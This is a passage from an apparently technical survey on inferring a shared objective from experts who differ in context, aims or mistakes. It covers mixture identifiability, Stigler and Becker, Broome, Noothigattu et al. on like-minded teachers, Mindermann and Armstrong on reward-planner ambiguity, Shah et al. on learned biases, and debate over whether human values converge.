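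Knowing which choices are impossible is enough to check this condition, but the learner also needs the probabilities in $M$ to calculate the shares. Suppose 10% of people choose $y$. The third type could be 10% of the population and always choose $y$, or 50% of the population and choose it 20% of the time. The theorem therefore describes when $p = M\pi$ has a unique solution for $\pi$ once $M$ is known. With two types, the solution is the earlier formula that uses a separate sample of raters whose reading of "helpful" is known.

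If each person makes three choices that are independent given the type, the learner can generically recover $M$ as well as the shares. The proof combines Kruskal's theorem with a matching condition for each choice. Kops and colleagues note that two choices are insufficient. The impossible choices can also label the types. If only the third type ever chooses $y$, the learner can tell which of the recovered types is the third.

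### What a shared objective adds

When the types share an objective, the learner can use every type's answers to estimate the same $\theta$. Suppose that a rater of type $t$ chooses the long answer to question $j$ with log-odds $\theta_j + c_t$. With $k$ types and $J$ questions, an unrestricted mixture, in which each type can behave in its own way, has $kJ + k - 1$ unknowns. The shared model has $J + 2k - 2$, with one context fixed because adding a constant to every $\theta_j$ and subtracting it from every $c_t$ leaves the log-odds unchanged. For three types and 100 questions, that is 104 unknowns instead of 302, and each new question adds one unknown instead of three.

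Demonstrations also involve far fewer unknowns when the reward is shared. With 18 states and 5 actions, three unrelated policies have 216 free probabilities, whereas one shared reward and three discount factors have 92 unknowns. But as with the nurses, the data may still not be enough to determine them.

A shared objective can make the types harder to recover. In the additive model, a rater's answers carry no information about the context beyond the number of long answers chosen. With $J$ questions, this total has $J+1$ possible values, so its distribution has only $J$ free probabilities, while the contexts and their shares make up $2k-1$ unknowns. The learner therefore needs $2k-1$ questions, which is seven for four types. The general theorem requires only five, but it allows exceptions, including the additive model. Differences between the $\theta_j$ are much easier to learn, since the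 conditional likelihood recovers them from two answers per rater, whatever the contexts.

### Inferring one expert's type

Once the learner has estimated each type's share and behaviour, it can use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that a given expert belongs to each type, as in the E-step of expectation-maximisation.

In the example with three questions, a thorough-minded rater chooses the long answer every time with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.504$, and a concise-minded rater with probability $0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.024$. Three long answers are therefore 21 times as likely from a thorough-minded rater, but thorough-minded raters are a quarter as common as concise-minded ones. The odds that a rater who made these choices is thorough-minded are 5.25 to 1, or a probability of 84%. For a rater who chose the long answer on the first two questions only, the probability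 is 36%.

If the learner assigned every rater to the more likely type, it would be wrong about 12% of them. It would call a rater thorough-minded only after three long answers, and so miss half of the thorough-minded raters. It would also estimate their share at 12%, the fraction of all raters who choose three long answers, instead of the true 20%. Averaging each rater's probability of being thorough-minded gives the correct share, which is why expectation-maximisation uses fractional memberships.

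Only more answers from the same rater would reduce these errors. After 12 independent answers from a thorough-minded rater, four to each kind of question, the odds would typically be about 200 to 1 in favour of the right type.

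## Telling a different context from a different aim or a mistake

The three-level model assumes that all the experts share an objective. By itself this assumption predicts nothing, because we can describe any collection of aims as one objective in many contexts. Suppose that expert $i$ has a personal utility function $u_i(a)$. Let the context be the expert's own code number, $c_i = i$, and define

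$$u(a,c) = u_c(a).$$

Every expert now has the same function $u$, and they differ only in $c$. If one intensive-care doctor wants patients to live as long as possible and another wants them to suffer as little as possible, their "shared objective" is long life in context 1 and little suffering in context 2. This objective fits both doctors perfectly but doesn't help us predict what a third doctor will do.

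Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, deliberately treat tastes as the same for everybody and explain differences in behaviour by prices, incomes and skills. People who have heard a lot of good music tend to want more of it. On their account, the taste for music has not changed, but past listening has built up a skill, so an hour of music now brings more enjoyment. They concede that nobody can prove such a thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. The thesis still has content, because attributing the change to skill leads to further predictions. Older people have fewer years left to benefit from the skill, so Stigler and Becker expect exposure to have a stronger effect on the young.

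The philosopher John Broome warns against reading too much into the common function. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, discusses an argument by Harsanyi and others that everyone has the same preferences once we include everything that causes them. In one of his examples, a person's age $t$ determines how they weigh comfort $x$ against excitement $y$:

$$U(x,y;t) = \tfrac{t}{100}\log x + \big(1-\tfrac{t}{100}\big)\log y.$$

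Dividing the formula by $t/100$ gives $\log x + (100/t - 1)\log y$, which leads to the same choices at every age. But if $x > y > 1$, the original formula rises with age and the new one falls, so neither shows whether the person likes getting older. Each formula only ranks the options separately at each age.

The same gap affects the average utility of the two painkiller answers, where A was better by 1 in 70% of contexts and worse by 4 in the rest. B has the higher average if raters are assumed to be equally noisy in every context. But if the raters who thought of blood thinners were more careful, with a noise scale one fifth as large, they would make the same choices with A worse by only 0.8. A would then be better on average by $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.46$.

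To put the contexts on one scale, the learner needs a judgement that compares them, such as how many readers a rater would bore with a needless warning to protect one who needs it. If the contexts are facts about the reader, every rater can answer this question, and raters who share an objective will give the same answer. If the contexts are the raters' own values, there may be no common answer. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with an adviser's values, and he expects the adviser to prefer the reverse. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, find such preferences less puzzling than other philosophers do, but they also doubt that these preferences are a basis for comparing people's wellbeing.

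### Restrictions that make the assumption testable

A shared objective has empirical content only if we limit what the context can do. Several limits are possible, and each suggests a test.

| The context is | This rules out | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A circumstance that someone could record or change, such as free beds | Lasting disagreement between doctors in the same circumstances | Set the circumstances for everyone, then ask each doctor more than once |
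| A feature of the workplace, not of the person | Doctors who keep their old habits on a new ward | Follow doctors who change wards |
| A single number with a known role, such as a planning horizon or a leaning towards long answers | Most patterns of choices across many questions | Estimate the number from some choices and predict the rest |
| Information | Disagreement between experts who know the same facts | Share the facts and ask again |

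For the first test, the survey of intensive-care staff in the West Midlands would have to state the number of free beds and nurses along with each patient's details. Any disagreement that persisted across repeated judgements would then have to come from something else, which could still be a circumstance the survey left out. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2014), which takes its title and framework from Stigler and Becker, reports an experiment that randomly changed people's opportunities and measured their attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence. People differed considerably at a single point in time, but their lives outside the experiment also differed.

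Whether one number per rater is enough can be tested quite sharply. In the additive model of long and short answers, among raters who chose the long answer to exactly one of questions A and B, the odds that it was B are about 7.4 to 1, whatever their leanings. The odds should be the same among those who chose the long answer to a third question and those who chose the short one. If they are 20 to 1 in one group and 2 to 1 in the other, and both groups are large, one number per rater is not enough.

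A failed test refutes only the restricted model. Researchers can always save the shared objective by adding another hidden circumstance, so they should choose their restrictions before they see the data. A successful test is not conclusive either, because a doctor who wants long life and one who wants little suffering will agree about every patient for whom the same treatment achieves both.

### Aims that scatter around a common one

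Experts may also have slightly different aims that resemble one another. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, write the reward as a weighted sum of known features, $w^\top \phi(s,a)$. Teacher $i$ has the weights

$$w_i = w^\star + \eta_i,$$

where $w^\star$ is the common aim and the noise $\eta_i$ is an independent draw for each teacher. Teachers act perfectly on their own weights. The learner sees one recorded sequence of actions from each of them, and wants a policy that does well under $w^\star$.

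The defense of the model draws on an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. Speakers of a language know its grammar but make errors because they get distracted or forget things, and people may likewise share moral rules that they follow imperfectly. But the formula does not depend on this interpretation. If the noise averages zero, $w^\star$ is the mean of the teachers' weights, so the model applies equally well to people who truly want different things and whose aims the learner has decided to average.

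The learner can do as well as the average teacher without finding $w^\star$. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of the features under policy $\pi$. The policy's expected reward is $w^{\star\top}\mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same $\mu$ earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. The learner therefore only has to match the average features in the records, which two standard methods (apprenticeship learning and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning) already do. The benchmark is a policy that picks one of the teachers at random and follows that teacher throughout. If no feature exceeds 1 in size and $w^\star$ has length at most 1, then matching the recorded features to within $\varepsilon/3$ gives a reward within $\varepsilon$ of this benchmark, with probability at least $1-\delta$, as long as the number of teachers $n$ and the length of each record $L$ satisfy

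$$n \ge \frac{72\, d \ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad L \ge \log_{1/\gamma} \frac{3\sqrt d}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this means about 266,000 teachers with 44 recorded steps each. (The total reward can be as high as 32 in this case, so an error of 1 is small.) Fewer teachers may be enough in practice, since the theorem covers the worst case.

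The average teacher may not be very good, though. Noothigattu and colleagues bound the expected gap between the average teacher and the best policy, which in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of features. Adding teachers does not close the gap, because some of them always follow poor policies.

### Three equally popular actions

Noothigattu and colleagues say that no learner can beat the average teacher in the worst case, and support this with an example in which one state has three actions. The numbers below follow their procedure for normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

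In an example with two features, the common aim gives each a weight of 1. Action *a* has features (0.5, 0.5) and is worth 1 under this aim. Actions *b* and *c* have features (1, −0.45) and (−0.45, 1) and are worth 0.55 each. A teacher chooses *a* only if both of their personal weights are positive and neither is more than 1.9 times the other. Only a third of teachers meet this condition, and the rest split evenly between *b* and *c* by symmetry, so the best action is no more popular than the others.

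Now add more pairs of features, with the roles of the actions rotated:

| Action | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.45, 1 | 1, −0.45 |
| *b* | 1, −0.45 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.45, 1 |
| *c* | −0.45, 1 | 1, −0.45 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If the common aim gives a weight of 1 to both features in one pair and 0 to the rest, the best action is *a* for the first pair, *b* for the second and *c* for the third. Suppose the noise affects only the two weights that the common aim sets to 1, so that teachers differ only about features that matter to them. Then all three aims produce the same distribution of policies, with a third of teachers choosing each action, so even infinitely many teachers would not reveal which action is best.

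An algorithm given only these shares must respond the same way to all three aims. If it chooses the best action with probability $p$, it earns $0.55 + 0.45p$. Its probabilities for *a*, *b* and *c* sum to 1, so at least one of them is no higher than a third. If that action is the best one, the algorithm earns at most 0.70. The average teacher earns 0.70 under every aim, and the best policy earns 1.

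Noothigattu and colleagues state the result for independent noise on every weight, including those whose true value is 0. Their proof sketch does not establish this, and the result is false for normal noise of known size. Such noise has the same distribution under every aim, so switching from the first aim to the second raises the reward of *b* by 0.45 for every teacher, lowers that of *a* by 0.45 and leaves *c* unchanged. Everyone who chose *b* still does, and some others now choose it too, so the learner can tell the two aims apart by the larger share of *b*. It is therefore hard to do better than the average teacher when the learner does not know how the teachers' aims are spread.

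If the learner knows this and there is only one state, it can search for weights that would produce the observed shares. Noothigattu and colleagues do this by gradient descent. The search can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global if, for each action, the differences between its features and those of the other actions are linearly independent. This requires at least as many features as there are other actions. To check that the answer is unique, the learner repeats the search, each time requiring a different action to be best. If none of these searches reproduces the shares, the original answer stands.

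Noothigattu and colleagues tested the method on three actions like those above, with two features and 500 simulated teachers. When *b* and *c* were only slightly worse than *a*, most teachers chose one of them, so the most popular action was always wrong. The method still found *a* every time over much of this range, because it took into account that few teachers would choose *a* even if it was best. It became unreliable only when almost nobody chose *a* or the noise was very large. They knew of no existing method that applied directly to problems with several states.

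### Mistakes

The softmax choice rule allows for random errors, but people also make the same mistake again and again. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and still finishes late after several sleepless nights. A learner that allows only for random errors cannot tell that the student underestimated the work.

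In *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) allow for mistakes of any kind by dividing a person into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour. The pair fits a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume that the learner knows $\pi$ completely, so it can predict everything the person will do. Even then, every reward function fits, because some planner always ignores the reward and produces $\pi$.

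Suppose a doctor always prescribes drug A. The ordinary explanation is that the doctor wants to cure patients and believes that A works. Three other explanations fit the same behavior: the doctor wants nothing and prescribes A mechanically, wants to prescribe A for its own sake and plans perfectly, or hates prescribing A but always chooses the worst available action.

If the context can include how an expert plans, observing more experts does not help identify the shared objective. We already know from the rewriting argument that we can always find some shared objective. Here any reward function fits, because we can give each expert a planner that turns it into whatever that expert did. Observing the experts in more environments can remove the shaping ambiguity, but it need not help with this problem, since a planner could respond to each environment differently.

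Acting on the wrong reward could be disastrous. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever a machine does in this situation, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why simplicity is not enough

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Since applying $p$ to $R$ gives $\pi$, no pair that fits can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. The three strange explanations of the doctor consist of little more than a description of $\pi$, so they are all close to this minimum. Reversing both parts of any pair, so that the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way, adds only a few symbols to the program.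 Simplicity therefore gives little reason to prefer a doctor who tries to save patients to one who tries to kill them and consistently fails.

They also argue, less formally, that a realistic explanation is much longer than the strange ones. It has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are, which behaviour alone does not determine. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic planner would need to include such effects. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and one person's can change over time.

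This part of the argument is weaker, because a description can be long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If people do act by combining wants with a planning process, the shortest program might do the same, and the strange explanations would then be slightly longer. Few physicists would accept a similar argument against simplicity, that an arbitrary list of events fits the data as well as a set of laws does. The reversed pair is still a problem, because it is only a few symbols longer than the realistic one, and a difference that small can depend on the choice of programming language.

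Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that learners need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want, or what counts as a mistake, that do not come from observing their behaviour. They suggest that people already share many of these, since we often agree about each other's motives. The later essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* adds that we usually attribute preferences to people in order to predict their behaviour, whereas a machine that serves them has to find out which preferences to satisfy. The preferences that best predict someone's behaviour may be a poor guide to which ones those are.

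### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues accept the impossibility result and ask how few assumptions would be enough. Their basic assumption is that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, even if the rewards differ. This is the opposite of the case where several experts share a reward but plan differently. The assumption does not exclude the reversed pair, so they add one of two others, each with its own algorithm.

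If the person's rewards are known for some tasks, the learner can train a neural network on those tasks to predict the person's behaviour from the rewards. It then freezes the network and searches for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in the other tasks.

If none of the rewards are known, the learner can assume the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate simulated agents that plan perfectly, then uses the network to make an initial estimate of the rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's real behaviour.

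The researchers tested both algorithms on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in small mazes. Some planned perfectly, some saw only nearby rewards, some gave in to temptation along the way, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Each of these also had a noisy version. The table shows how much reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two methods use the same kind of network but assume a fixed planner.

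| Method | All 12 kinds | Perfect planner | Noisy planner | Noisy and easily tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 52.8 |
| Assume noisy planning | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 77.3 |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 98.5 |
| Learn the planner, no rewards known | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| Exact planning calculation, no network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

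On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. Shah and colleagues still call their findings mixed, because the network can only approximate good planning. The exact calculation did better on all six noise-free demonstrators, including the biased ones, so for these the harm from approximating outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. It did far worse on most of the noisy demonstrators, and its average across all 12 is well below that of either learning method.

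Without the initial training on perfect planners, the reward score fell to 2.6%, but the model became better at predicting what the demonstrators would do in new mazes. For perfect planners, for example, its accuracy rose from 63.6% to 72.4%. A model can therefore predict behaviour well without having found the right reward, as Mindermann and Armstrong argued. Finding the right reward depended mostly on the assumption that people are nearly optimal.

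The later paper *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) returns to several experts with one reward. It assumes that the learner has an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on how much reward demonstrator $k$ loses by planning badly. The learner rules out every reward under which any demonstrator's loss would exceed that demonstrator's limit, so the set of remaining rewards can only shrink as more demonstrators join. The paper proves that this set can close in on the rewards that make the best policy optimal even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the limits are tight and the demonstrators' combined strengths cover enough of the problem.

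In one test, a grid had 20 portals that worked as shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew about only one of them. The error was how much worse than optimal the truly best policy looked under the learned reward. It fell from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, while a maximum-entropy method's error stayed at about 0.55. In another test, a small language model was trained on five demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. It ranked the correct solution above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy.

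The normative assumption is the set of limits $\epsilon_k$, which the learner must be given. If they are unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them gradually. The method also doesn't test whether the demonstrators share an aim. A flat reward fits any behaviour, so the method never excludes it, and the set of remaining rewards cannot be empty even if the demonstrators want opposite things.

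### Would the same information lead to the same values?

If experts disagree only because they know or believe different things, giving them all the same information should bring them together. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, explains how one set of basic values can produce different wants. A person values an outcome $o$ partly for itself and partly for its effects on other outcomes:

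$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_j \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_j).$$

The impact depends on how much the person believes $o$ changes the probability of $x_j$. Suppose two people both value catching flu at −10 and the sore arm from a vaccination at −0.5. One believes vaccination cuts the risk of flu from 20% to 5%, so its value to them is $-0.5 + 0.15 \times 10 = 1$. The other believes vaccination has no effect on the risk, so its value to them is −0.5. They have the same $r$ but make opposite choices. A convincing trial of the vaccine would make them agree, but it might not if they disagreed about how bad flu is.

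Writers on AI safety disagree about how far such agreement would go. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* discusses a proposal to learn a utility function accurate enough that a machine maximising it could make the world better than people could on their own. It sets practical limits aside and allows the learner to place people in any simulated environment, with false memories of how they got there. One commenter objects that people with different life experiences would become different people with different values, so the learner would not find a single consistent function. The essay's author replies that, if so, any plan to find the true human utility function is doomed.

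The case for convergence begins with the result that ideal reasoners who share the same starting assumptions and pool what they know should end up with the same beliefs. One commenter infers that experience would not make people's values diverge either, to the extent that those values rest on correct reasoning. The author answers that this holds for *instrumental* values, such as wanting a vaccination to avoid flu, but not for *terminal* values, the things people want for their own sake. On this view, two people could agree about every fact and still want different things, without either having made a mistake.

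The commenter then falls back on a weaker claim, that experience may change values in regular ways. If so, the learner could find out how values are distributed in the population, even if those values never converge. In the three-level model, it would recover something like $G$ but no shared $\theta$. Another participant asks what the machine should maximise in that case. The commenter's best answer is an idea from the researcher Eric Drexler, that technology could bring large gains by everyone's standards. This would postpone many conflicts, but people would still have to divide whatever is scarce.

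The order in which people hear arguments may also affect their values. One participant suspects that he would have different values if he had read the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky before the ethicist Peter Singer. He still hopes that, without outside manipulation, his values would end up close to what he now considers most important. The objector suggests first learning how people want their lives to go, perhaps after giving them time and support to think, and then learning their values only from lives of that kind. The author points out that this assumes people are right about how they want their lives to go, and the objector admits that he is probably mistaken about this himself.

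Researchers could test part of this dispute by giving people the same arguments in different random orders. If the order still affected people's considered judgements weeks later, "what the experts would want if they had the same information" would not define a single objective, even for one expert.
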